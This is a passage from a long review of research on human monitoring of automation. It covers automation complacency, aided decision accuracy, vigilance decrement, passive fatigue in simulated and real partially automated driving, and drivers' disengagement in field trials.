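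The full model of Parasuraman and Manzey is more open to this criticism. It could accommodate almost any result after the fact, because it includes personality, attitudes, workload, fatigue, motivation, reliability and experience, and allows attention to fail without any trace in a person's eye movements. It is most useful as a list of factors to vary in an experiment, though some have much better evidence than others. The effect of competing tasks has good experimental support, while the feedback from uneventful experience fits the findings but is harder to observe directly.

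### When checking makes decisions worse

All of this assumes that a person who checks carefully will correct the automation when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. That is usually true for engine gauges, but much less so for medical scans or baggage X-rays, where the aid may be better at the task than the person checking it.

When an aid is more accurate than the person using it, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone. Tobias Rieger, Linda Onnasch, Eileen Roesler and Dietrich Manzey discuss this pattern in *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (2025), and In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* explains the argument for general readers. In-Mind gives the example of diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans, where experienced radiologists were right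 about 60% of the time and an AI system about 80%, but doctors working with the system did worse than the system alone. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) also describes performance between that of the person and that of the aid as a general finding.

Some arithmetic explains why this happens. Suppose an aid is right with probability $r$, a person corrects a share $k$ of its errors, and she wrongly overrides a share $f$ of its correct answers. Together they are right with probability

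$$r(1-f) + (1-r)k$$

and she improves on the aid only if $(1-r)k > rf$. As the aid gets better, it makes fewer errors for her to correct and gives more correct answers for her to spoil. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, she has to be 99 times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right.

The students who looked for a soldier in slides of Fort Sill show the effect. They were right on 73% of the slides that the contrast detector got wrong, and wrong on 13% of those it got right.

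| Detector alone | Student and detector together |
|---|---|
| 60% | 81% |
| 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 86% |

The same student greatly improves the results of a poor detector but slightly worsens those of a good one. Once the detector is right more than about 85% of the time, it does better without her. She is no less attentive with the good detector, and asking her to try harder might not help, because she would also find more reasons to override correct answers.

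In-Mind suggests several reasons why people override good advice: they feel responsible for the decision and want to contribute to it, they underestimate the aid's accuracy, and they trust human judgement more than a machine's. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) also reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, possibly because they expect it to be perfect and react too strongly to its errors. None of these is a failure to pay attention. Attention also matters less here, because even an attentive person can identify the aid's wrong answers only by using her own judgement, which is worse than the aid's.

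Complacency is still a concern even when automation is accurate. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with the help of a simulated face-recognition system. Those who trusted the system improved more with its help but were also more likely to endorse its errors. On average, even they were less accurate than the system alone. This shortfall isn't inevitable, since nearly half of all participants (46.3%) did at least as well as the system.

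*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* found both disuse and misuse in the same experiment. People gave too little weight to very good aids and too much to poor ones, which suggests that they don't adjust enough to the quality of the advice. If so, an experimenter can find evidence for either error by choosing a very good or a poor aid, and an experiment with a single aid can't show which error is more common in general.

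Higher reliability doesn't always make people accept more bad advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people trusted highly reliable automation more and accepted its correct advice more often. But overall they rejected wrong advice just as often as people with less reliable automation did. If the attention view is right, people who trust a system more should look less hard for its errors. It may matter that these people had to decide whether to accept each piece of advice, which prompted them to look at every case. Someone watching gauges or a lane-keeping system has to remember to look.

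That difference also limits the argument against checking. A driver who looks up and sees her car heading for the barrier needs no special skill to know that something is wrong, and she will hardly ever mistake good steering for bad. In the formula, her $k$ is close to 1 and her $f$ close to 0, so she improves on even a very reliable system if she looks in time.

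## The view that monitors miss failures because they are tired and underloaded

Some researchers think people miss failures mainly because watching a system that hardly ever needs help is tiring, dull or both. Someone who has done it for a while may be barely alert and react late, or not at all, to a failure in plain view. If they are right, taking away a driver's phone so that she looks at the road won't be enough to make her a reliable monitor.

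Molloy and Parasuraman's volunteers who watched only a simple display, and did worse as time went on, fit this view well.

### What wears a monitor out

In the 1940s, prompted by the problems of radar operators, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps the longer they watched. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews later work on this decline, known as the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, which is surprisingly fast for what most people would call tiredness, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes.

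McWilliams and Ward think partial driving automation creates the same conditions, because the driver must watch for a long time with little to do and rarely needs to act. They cite an automated vehicle that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two to four hours at motorway speed.

Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. Joel Warm and his colleagues argued that keeping watch is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than a person can replenish them. This explains why people often rate dull monitoring tasks as demanding and stressful. Others blame underload, meaning too little work. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* describes one version, in which a lack of work lowers a person's arousal. Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that attentional capacity shrinks to fit an easy task,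 so a driver has less of it when something suddenly happens.

A driver may also have plenty of capacity but put in too little effort if the task seems easy and she underestimates its demands. McWilliams and Ward add mind-wandering, in which a bored person's attention turns to her own thoughts.

These explanations call for different remedies. If watching exhausts a driver's mental resources, designers should make the task easier or let her stop. But if she has too little to do, an easier task could worsen the problem.

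Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013), describe making a task harder as a way to tell whether a tired person has lost resources or is withholding effort. The harder task should worsen the effects of fatigue in someone short of resources, but lessen them in someone withholding effort, because she should notice that the task needs more effort and try harder.

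Matthews and Desmond had found the second pattern in 2002. After a fatiguing drive in a simulator, people steered less accurately on straight roads but not on curves, where driving takes more work. They also made fewer small steering corrections on the straights. It seems they could still steer well but did so only when the road obviously required it. These people were driving, though, and could see from a curve that they needed to pay attention, whereas an automated car usually gives no such cue.

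### Seeing less or reporting less

A monitor who catches fewer failures may have become worse at telling failures from normal operation, or she may tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before she reports a failure. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by comparing hits (failures she reports) with false alarms (normal events she reports as failures).

The theory assumes that every event gives her some evidence that something is wrong, with more evidence on average from real failures, and that she responds when the evidence passes a threshold. If the evidence from failures and from normal events follows two bell curves of equal width, her sensitivity is the distance between their centres:

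$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviation units, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Raising the threshold lowers both hits and false alarms but leaves $d'$ the same.

Suppose a monitor starts her watch with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, and an hour later catches only 60% of failures.

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
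|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 |
| An hour later, if she has become more cautious | 60% | 3% | 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13 |
| An hour later, if she has become less sensitive | 60% | 10% | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 |

Either way, she misses twice as many failures as before. If her false alarms have fallen to 3%, she can still distinguish failures as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. That may be sensible if failures have turned out to be rarer than she expected, and she could probably reverse it if someone told her that misses matter more than false alarms. If her false alarms are still at 10%, she has lost sensitivity, and asking her to report more readily would raise her false alarms as well as her hits.

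Researchers can make this calculation only if people face many events. If a driver faces one emergency and reacts too late, researchers can't tell from that alone whether she saw the danger late or waited too long to act.

### Saxby's drivers and the van

Saxby and colleagues tried to produce active and passive fatigue separately and measured how each affected drivers. In two simulator experiments, they randomly assigned students to one of three kinds of drive. Some had to correct for frequent gusts of wind, which was meant to cause active fatigue. Others sat in a fully automated car, which was meant to cause passive fatigue. The rest drove normally.

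The students in the automated car didn't have to steer or use the pedals, but they had to watch two red diamonds at the top of the screen and press a control if either turned into an arrow. An arrow would have meant that the automation had failed, which never happened.

The first experiment measured how 108 students felt, with 12 students for each combination of the three drives and three durations (10, 30 or 50 minutes). Students in the automated car lost the most task engagement and rated their workload the lowest. Students who drove in the wind rated their workload the highest and became the most distressed, but they ended up more engaged than those who had driven normally. The loss of engagement is not a new finding, because the group's 2007 paper used the same students.

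This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fatigue comes only from working too hard for too long. It also doesn't fit well with the idea that the students were withholding effort. Those in the automated car said they had concentrated about as much as those who drove normally, and they were no more likely to say they had mentally avoided the task. Saxby and colleagues conclude that these students hadn't just given up, although people may not notice or admit that they have stopped trying.

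In the second experiment, 168 students in six groups of 28 drove for 10 or 30 minutes. Then the wind stopped, the automation switched off, and everyone drove by hand for four minutes on a flat, straight road. About two and a half minutes in, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

| Drive before the test | Average time to brake |
|---|---|
| Wind gusts | 1.16 s |
| Normal driving | 1.22 s |
| Full automation | 1.38 s |

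Students braked 0.16 seconds later after automation than after normal driving, which at 100 km/h would take a car another 4.4 metres. Those who had been in the automated car were also slower to steer than those who had driven in the wind (1.02 seconds against 0.65). But the wind group had just spent 10 or 30 minutes practising quick steering corrections, so the braking times are the better evidence. The averages leave out 11 students who never braked and 22 who never steered.

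All 28 students who had spent 30 minutes in the automated car hit the van. Most students crashed in every condition, however, so this result is less striking than it sounds. Even if each of the 28 had a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the van, there was about a 5% chance that all of them would hit it. When Saxby and colleagues combined the 10-minute and 30-minute drives, the share of students who crashed did differ significantly between the three conditions and was highest with automation.

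Lane-keeping gave the opposite result. Before the van appeared, students who had been in the automated car wandered across their lane the least, although the difference was significant only in comparison with those who had driven in the wind. The comparison leaves out the first 30 seconds, when they were still getting used to the wheel. Someone who measured only lane-keeping could therefore have concluded that automation had helped the drivers. Saxby and colleagues suggest that very steady steering can go with a reduced ability to respond to anything else.

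The biggest weakness of this experiment is that only the students in the automated car had to take over before the test. They had been driving themselves for two and a half minutes when the van pulled out, while everyone else had been driving for at least 12. They may have reacted slowly because they were passively fatigued, or because they were still concentrating on steering and so noticed the van late. The second explanation, which belongs to the attention view, could also explain their good lane-keeping.

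A group that took over after only a minute of automation could have helped to settle whether fatigue or the takeover itself slowed braking. If that group had braked just as slowly, the takeover would have been the cause. The shortest automated drive lasted ten minutes, and Saxby and colleagues report a significant effect on braking only for the type of drive, not its length. Ten minutes may be enough for passive fatigue to develop, but if fatigue builds up over time, braking should have been slower after 30 minutes.

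### Failures during the drive

Desmond, Hancock and Monette (1998), in *Fatigue and automation-induced impairments in simulated driving performance*, had each driver complete one manual drive and one automated drive. Early, midway and late in the automated drive, the system failed and the car headed for the edge of the road. The driver had to steer until the system came back. At the same stages of the manual drive, a gust of wind pushed the car just as far in the same direction.

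Drivers recovered better from the gusts than from the failures. Both drives left them more tired, with more physical and perceptual symptoms of fatigue, so tiredness alone doesn't explain the difference. Desmond and colleagues argue that automation makes driving seem less demanding, and that tired drivers then put in too little effort. Matthews and Desmond later gave the same explanation for poor steering on straight roads.

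Comparing each person with herself rules out one group having had better drivers. But the failures were harder to respond to than the gusts. Someone who is already steering can correct a drift by turning the wheel a little further, while someone in an automated car has to realise that the system has failed and start driving. Even a fresh and attentive person might do that less smoothly.

### Watching for badly stopped cars

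Measuring a person's sensitivity to hazards requires presenting many of them. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) did this in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, where people monitored the road during a 40-minute automated drive. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the task demanding and distressing, and had trouble staying engaged.

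Greenlee's drivers rated their workload as high, while Saxby's students in the automated car rated theirs as low. This is probably because the drivers had to keep making difficult judgements, whereas the students were waiting for a conspicuous arrow that never appeared.

Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up with 60 drivers, which used much the same procedure. The simulated car drove itself through fog, past other cars that had stopped at junctions. Each stopped car was visible for a third of a second. Most had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and the automation couldn't detect these. Drivers had to press a button whenever they saw a car sticking out.

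To find out whether overload or underload was to blame, the researchers varied how much watching the drivers had to do. Some drivers passed a stopped car every two seconds and others every four. For some, the cars alternated predictably between the left and right sides of the road, and for others the side was random.

Drivers detected a larger share of the dangerous cars when there were fewer cars to inspect and when they knew which side to look at. The researchers took this as evidence of overload, since bored drivers should have done better with more to do. The result does count against the idea that any extra work helps, but a harder task usually produces more mistakes even in people who are fresh. If the extra work had been draining the drivers' mental resources, their performance should also have fallen faster over the 40 minutes when the task was harder. The researchers report no significant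 difference in the rate of decline, though with only 15 drivers in each group, they could easily have missed one.

Detections fell measurably only between the first ten minutes and the second. False alarms fell too, so some of the drop may have come from drivers becoming more cautious about reporting a danger. In the practice drive, 10% of the cars had been dangerous, compared with about 5% (one in 19) in the main drive. Drivers who expected the practice rate to continue would have had good reason to start requiring stronger evidence before pressing the button.

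A later experiment by Greenlee's group is more useful for separating overload from underload, because it gave the same 40-minute hazard task to people in automated and manual cars. According to the summary in *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), people in both cars detected fewer hazards over time, but only those in the automated car became less able to tell hazards from non-hazards. They also became more prone to false alarms, so greater reluctance to report hazards can't explain their decline, since it would have made false alarms rarer.

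People in the manual car had to steer as well as look for hazards, so the overload explanation predicts that they would tire faster, but their performance declined less. This result favours underload, and it came from the group whose earlier experiment is the main evidence for overload. The manual drivers' hits still fell, so their sensitivity or their caution must have changed at least slightly, though presumably too little to be statistically significant.

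### What brain recordings add

Researchers have looked for signs of fatigue in drivers of automated cars by studying their eyes and by recording the electrical activity of their brains with electrodes on the head (EEG). They can't judge a driver's fatigue from how well the car stays in its lane, because the automation does the steering.

Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people complete two one-hour night drives in a simulator, one automated and one in which they steered. In both, they passed a parked car every four to six seconds and pressed a button if it stuck out into the lane. Alpha waves, a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen when people are drowsy or their attention turns inwards, were stronger in the automated drive and increased over time in both drives. People's eyes were also two to three times as closed in the automated drive. Yet they rated themselves about equally sleepy after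 the two drives, so they may not have been fully aware of the difference.

Even so, an hour of automation did almost no harm to how well they judged the parked cars, the measure that matters most for safety. They judged about 99% correctly in both drives. Their reactions were slightly faster at first in the automated drive than in the manual one, then slowed to about the same speed, but the two drives didn't differ significantly in any ten-minute period.

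The cars in this experiment stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, about ten times as long as in Greenlee's follow-up. If a driver's attention lapses for two seconds, she may never see a car that is visible for a third of a second, but she will only be late in noticing one that stays for 3.5 seconds. The same loss of alertness can therefore cause many misses in one experiment and hardly any in another. Real failures probably fall in between. A car drifting towards a barrier stays visible until it hits, but a driver who notices it two seconds late may have no time to steer.

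The recordings are also hard to interpret. In the manual drive, a gust of wind hit the car every 12 to 15 seconds, so the comparison was between automation and fairly busy steering. Alpha waves tend to weaken when people move and search a scene, so some of the difference may reflect steering rather than alertness. The difference appeared in the first ten minutes and didn't grow significantly, which suggests that having less to do lowered people's alertness from the start. Alpha activity rose gradually over the hour by about the same amount with and without automation.

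Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, looked for an effect of underload before much fatigue could develop. Twenty people completed six drives of about five minutes each, three of them automated. During the drives, they heard a tone every second and pressed a button when it was high-pitched. The researchers measured the P3, a brain response that occurs about a third of a second after a high-pitched tone and is larger when people give the tone more attention.

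The P3, a brain response to the tones, was smaller in the automated drives, even though people rated those drives as less demanding. They seem to have given the tones less attention, whereas drivers with a fixed amount of attention should have had more left for them. Either their capacity had shrunk, as Young and Stanton proposed, or they were making less effort at everything. Solís-Marcos and colleagues couldn't tell which. People still responded correctly to more than 98% of the tones in every condition, and just as quickly with automation as without, so the smaller P3 made no practical difference. The P3 also shrank from the first drive to the last, as one would expect if people were also getting tired.

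Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, did find worse performance. Their 48 drivers had to brake whenever a picture appeared at the side of the road, about once a minute for an hour. Between 30 and 40 minutes, those in automated cars took an average of 1.77 seconds to react and those driving manually took 1.41. The gap was similar in the last ten minutes, but there was no significant difference between 40 and 50 minutes, which is odd if fatigue was steadily building up. The drivers also stopped every ten minutes to fill in a questionnaire, which may have refreshed them. The article gives identical test statistics for reaction time and accuracy, probably because of a copying error, so its numbers need checking.

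### Testing the two accounts

The attention account and the fatigue account lead to different predictions about how well monitors perform when they have more to do, when they have nothing else to do, and as time passes. The fatigue account has to be split in two, because extra work should make monitoring worse if monitors' mental resources are exhausted, but better if they are underloaded.

| | Attention is elsewhere | Resources run out | Too little to do, or too little effort |
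|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors get another task | More misses | More misses, especially later | Fewer misses |
| Monitoring is the only task | Few misses | Misses increase over time | Misses increase over time |
| Time passes | More misses if the system seems reliable | More misses, however reliable it seems | More misses if the task is dull |

Results differ on whether extra work helps or harms monitoring. In the 1993 experiments, people who only had to watch gauges caught nearly every failure, while those who also had to steer and manage fuel missed many. In Greenlee's later comparison, however, steering protected people's sensitivity to hazards.

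A likely reason is that the extra work was of a different kind. Drivers have to watch the lane to steer, and the hazards were cars sticking out into it. Steering a target on a computer screen provides no information about engine gauges, even when the gauges are in the same place. If this is right, extra work helps when it makes people use the information that would reveal a failure, and harms when it makes them use other information. No experiment described here tested this directly, but a researcher could easily do so by giving monitors two equally demanding side tasks, only one of which depends on the display they are supposed to watch.

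Results from people who did nothing but monitor are also mixed. Those who watched only engine gauges did well for half an hour, as the attention account predicts, and Scanlon's drivers did well for an hour. Greenlee's drivers and the people who watched Molloy and Parasuraman's simple display got worse. Greenlee's drivers had handed over their phones and watches, so those could not have distracted them. Defenders of the attention account can argue that the drivers' minds wandered, and that may be true. But if people's minds wander because a task is dull, a designer would have to make the task less dull.

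Each account has at least one result that is hard to explain with the other. A 1993 study found that people missed far more failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, which fits the attention account better than the fatigue and underload account. Exhaustion and boredom should not depend that heavily on whether the failure rate changes every ten minutes.

The decline in detections among Greenlee's drivers supports the fatigue account. In the follow-up, the automation failed to detect a dangerous car about every 38 or 75 seconds, depending on the group. No driver could have come to believe that it didn't need watching, so the learned carelessness in Parasuraman and Manzey's model can't explain why detections fell. Adjusting to rarer hazards after the practice drive could explain part of the fall in that experiment, but not the loss of sensitivity in the later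 one.

The length of the drives also distinguishes underload from fatigue. The weaker brain responses appeared in five-minute drives, the stronger alpha waves within ten minutes, and the slower braking after automated drives as short as ten minutes. Few people are worn out after sitting in a car for ten minutes, so "underloaded" describes most of these drivers better than "tired" does, and giving them something useful to do may help more than a rest break. A driver who has been monitoring for three hours could well be both tired and underloaded, but nobody in these simulators monitored for that long.

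A simple test could separate fatigue from trust by interrupting a long monitoring session to give some people a short rest and show others a failure that the automation had missed. If people had stopped checking because they trusted the system, seeing the missed failure should make them check again, and the rest should make little difference. If they had run out of mental resources, the rest should help more. The test would also need a third group who saw something equally startling but unrelated to the automation, because any surprise might make a bored person more alert for a few minutes.

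Outside the laboratory, underload and misplaced attention will often occur together. A driver with nothing to do may pick up her phone to stay awake and miss a failure while she is reading. Camera footage of her eyes off the road would look like clear evidence of misplaced attention, but she might never have picked up the phone if she had had more to do.

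## Whether the simulator findings hold on real roads

Most experiments on drivers' fatigue and monitoring take place in simulators, where nobody gets hurt. A simulator has absolute validity if drivers' measurements in it match those in a real car, and relative validity if the measurements differ but the differences between conditions go in the same direction. In Saxby's study, for example, students braked 0.16 seconds later after automated driving than after normal driving. Whether the delay on a motorway would be 0.1 or 0.3 seconds matters much less than whether there would be one at all.

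### Why simulators may mislead

The risk of a crash helps to keep a driver alert, and a simulator removes it. *Adaptive automation*, an experiment on automation that takes over when the driver looks away, is an extreme case. Each drive lasted 350 seconds, with no obstacles or other traffic. Participants faced no penalty for leaving their lane, but got a better score for doing well at a second task. The researchers acknowledge that people may have concentrated on that task more than they would in real life.

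Other features of simulators could make people more careful than they are on the road. In the follow-up to Greenlee's experiment, the automation missed a dangerous car about once a minute, while the driver of the real vehicle that McWilliams and Ward describe had to take over only every 150 to 250 miles. People who see a failure every minute have little chance to become complacent. Participants are also often students who are new to the system and drive for an hour at most. So a simulator can exaggerate boredom on a single drive and still understate the effect of several weeks without a failure.

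Simulator participants also can't do much to stay awake. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) point out in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* that controlled experiments limit drivers' natural ways of fighting fatigue. On a real road, a bored driver can turn on the radio, stop for coffee or switch the automation off.

### Why road studies may mislead too

Drivers in road studies face real danger and bring their everyday habits, but they are volunteers who know a camera is filming them, so they may behave better than usual, especially at first.

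Failures are also too rare to study directly. Cooper and colleagues analysed 124 hours of automated driving, or about 12,400 kilometres at 100 km/h. American drivers have very roughly one police-reported crash every 800,000 kilometres. If nobody crashes in $n$ kilometres, a standard approximation puts the highest crash rate that is still plausible (with 95% confidence) at

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Driving 12,400 kilometres without a crash doesn't rule out a crash rate as high as one every 4,100 kilometres or so, nearly 200 times the usual rate. A study of this size can't show that automation is safe, so researchers have to measure things that ought to make crashes more likely, such as yawning or using a phone.

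The hardest problem in on-road studies is that drivers choose when to use automation. If they switch it on when the road is empty and off when it is busy, differences between automated and manual driving may be partly due to traffic.

### Several weeks of commuting

Cooper and colleagues designed their study to deal with this problem. They lent 30 people a car with partial driving automation for six to eight weeks of commuting around Salt Lake City. None of the drivers had used such a system before. Each week, the researchers picked one day at random on which the driver had to leave the automation off, and compared it with a day of similar weather on which the driver could choose whether to use it. The people who coded the videos covered the automation indicators with tape until they had recorded everything else, so that their expectations about automation couldn't bias what they recorded.

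When drivers had the choice, they used the automation more than 70% of the time on interstates. Individual drivers ranged from 25% to 99%, and the average hardly changed over the weeks. The researchers had encouraged drivers to use it whenever they felt comfortable, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people would use it unprompted.

Drivers used the automation less when conditions were demanding, most often because of traffic that slowed them down. Automation may save a driver little effort in bad weather or roadworks, because she has to watch it more closely there. This could explain why drivers didn't use it more in those conditions, even if people hand over tasks mainly to save effort. But Riley's students and pilots didn't use automation more when they were busier either, although their automation worked just as well then.

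The coders looked for yawning, heavy eyelids and nodding heads as signs of fatigue. Drivers showed these signs more when using the automation than when they had chosen to drive manually, but not significantly more than on the days without automation. Drivers' choices about when to use the automation could alone produce this pattern. Suppose that drivers show signs of fatigue 4% of the time on quiet stretches and 2% on busy ones, whether or not the automation is on. If three-quarters of the commute is quiet and they use the automation only there, they would show signs of fatigue 4% of the time with the automation on, 2% when they choose to drive manually, and 3.5% on days without automation.

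| Driving condition | Stretches it covers | Time with signs of fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on | Quiet | 4% |
| Manual by choice | Busy | 2% |
| Day without automation | Both | 3.5% |

In this example, the automation seems to double fatigue but has no effect on it. Cooper and colleagues found the same order, with fatigue on the day without automation in the middle. They conclude that drivers used automation when they were already at risk of fatigue.

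The example also shows that the day without automation isn't a perfect control, because it includes busy stretches on which drivers would have switched the automation off. Comparing the two whole days would be fairer (3.5% against 3.5% in the example). The imperfect control should make automation look more tiring than it is, so it is somewhat reassuring that the difference wasn't significant. There may still have been an effect, though, since drivers showed more fatigue on average with automation. The videos also covered only daylight, and a driver can lose interest in the road without yawning.

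Fidgeting, which the researchers treated as a possible sign of boredom, gave a similar result. Drivers fidgeted more with the automation on than when they had chosen manual driving, but they fidgeted most on the days when they had to do without it. (One passage in the article's discussion reports the first of these differences the wrong way round.)

Drivers became more relaxed over the weeks. The cars warned them more often for not holding the wheel or not watching the road, and some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance to silence with a light touch on the wheel. Drivers also texted more after the first week, but this increase was about the same with and without automation. They may have been more careful in the first week because they were being filmed, or because they weren't used to the car.

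None of this shows whether a particular driver is more likely to hand control to the automation when she is tired. Stapel and colleagues' 2022 trial offers slightly more direct evidence. Cooper and colleagues cite it because its drivers used automation at a similar rate (57% to 63% of the time on highways). Those drivers used automation more as a trip went on, as they would if fatigue made them hand over control, but time of day had no clear effect. The increase could also have occurred without fatigue, because trips tend to start in town and reach the open road later.

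### Brain and heart recordings on the road

Scanlon's drivers had stronger alpha waves, the brain rhythm associated with drowsiness, when a simulated car drove itself. David Strayer, Monika Lohani and their co-workers made similar recordings in real cars. For *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues tested 71 drivers on two interstates, one busy and fairly straight, the other quiet and winding. Each person drove for about 20 minutes at a time, with and without automation. The researchers recorded brain and heart activity, and drivers pressed a switch whenever a small motor on their arm vibrated.

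Alpha waves were slightly weaker with automation, the opposite of what Scanlon and colleagues found. Drivers also said they felt more nervous and more excited. Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers paid slightly more attention to the road when the automation was on, but the differences were tiny, with automation accounting for at most 2.7% of the variation in any measure.

Drivers also responded more slowly to the vibrations and missed more of them when automation was on. The researchers took this to mean that the road was occupying more of the drivers' attention. But they note elsewhere in the report that a drowsy driver would also respond slowly and miss vibrations, so the brain recordings and questionnaires are better evidence that these drivers were alert.

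The drivers were unlikely to be drowsy because they had all slept for at least six hours, a researcher was sitting beside them, and the motor vibrated every three to five seconds, or roughly 270 times in a 20-minute drive. Many were probably also nervous about a system they had only just learned to use. The study shows that automation doesn't always make drivers less alert within minutes, although the simulator findings might suggest that it does. But it can't show how automation affects someone driving home alone after months with the same car.

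Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, tested whether the nervousness wears off. They studied the same 30 commuters as Cooper's article, so the two sets of findings are not independent. The commuters did the vibration task on test drives before and after their weeks with the car. On the first drive, they seemed to pay more attention to the road with automation than without. By the second, their attention with automation had fallen, but only on the simpler of two highways, and the brain recordings showed no such fall. In surveys, the commuters said they did more things unrelated to driving while the automation was on and were increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander.

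### A month with Pilot Assist

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found a larger change. Ten volunteers each spent four weeks driving a Volvo with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which adds steering. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. The longer drivers used Pilot Assist, the more often they were disengaged. Cruise control alone did not have this effect, which suggests that the increase came from automating the steering.

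The size of the change is uncertain. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the trial with MIT, announced the results in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The announcement now carries a correction because of errors in coding the videos. According to the corrected figures, drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

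*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data from these ten drivers (group A) and added 19 others (groups B and C). In that analysis, the figure of 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks, not with the beginning of the trial. The figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 88. The table shows how much time drivers spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

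| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Time on other activities with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Time on other activities with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Time on other activities in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
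| Time on other activities in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |

The results for groups A and B look like complacency developing. In the first two weeks, these drivers did fewer other things with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, perhaps because they were as wary as Strayer's drivers. By the last two weeks they did more.

But the drivers hardly used the system. The ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour in the last two weeks, or six minutes each. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, less than four minutes for the whole group. The ten drivers in group B spent about nine minutes eating, grooming and so on, and a few long episodes could account for most of that.

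Group C used Pilot Assist for nearly 26 hours, so its figures are much more dependable. These drivers spent about a third of that time on other activities, roughly twice the share when they drove manually, but they did so from the start. Unlike the other groups, they had training that emphasised the system's benefits and a software update that made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent, which should have made them more careful if anything. They also drove more. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that spending a lot of time on roads where the system works well may have made them relax sooner.

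The trial had no days on which drivers had to leave the automation off, so their choices about when to use it may explain part of the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving. Cooper's drivers also texted more with automation than when they had chosen to drive manually, but not significantly more than on the days without it. The comparison over time in groups A and B is therefore more interesting, although it is based on few hours, because drivers who always prefer quiet roads for automation should do so in the first two weeks as well as the last.

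Some owners report similar lapses. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla user recalls forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and alerted the driver to take over.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Researchers can stage failures on a test track that would be too dangerous on a public road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) did this with 106 drivers in three experiments, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car as it followed another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the lead vehicle moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to act to avoid hitting.

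Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into an obstacle while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes. The researchers conclude that these drivers didn't understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

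Their mistake resembles that of laboratory participants who called up every reading they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis. It doesn't fit the simplest version of the attention view, since the drivers were looking in the right place. It also doesn't look much like drowsiness, although half an hour of supervision could have made some of them slower to realise what was happening. A simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had a similar result. Drivers acted later with partial automation than when driving manually, but there was no reliable difference in how soon they looked at a hazard.

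Drivers on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them hit anything solid. The 28% also includes drivers whose obstacle was the garbage bag, and running over a bag can be safer than swerving. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many drivers would hit a stopped car on a motorway. It is better evidence that watching the road and holding the wheel don't guarantee a response.

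### What crash investigators found

According to Ian Reagan, investigators had named driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash involving partial automation for which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had seen an investigation by 2020. The earliest investigation that Reagan and colleagues cite is of a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on that crash in 2017.

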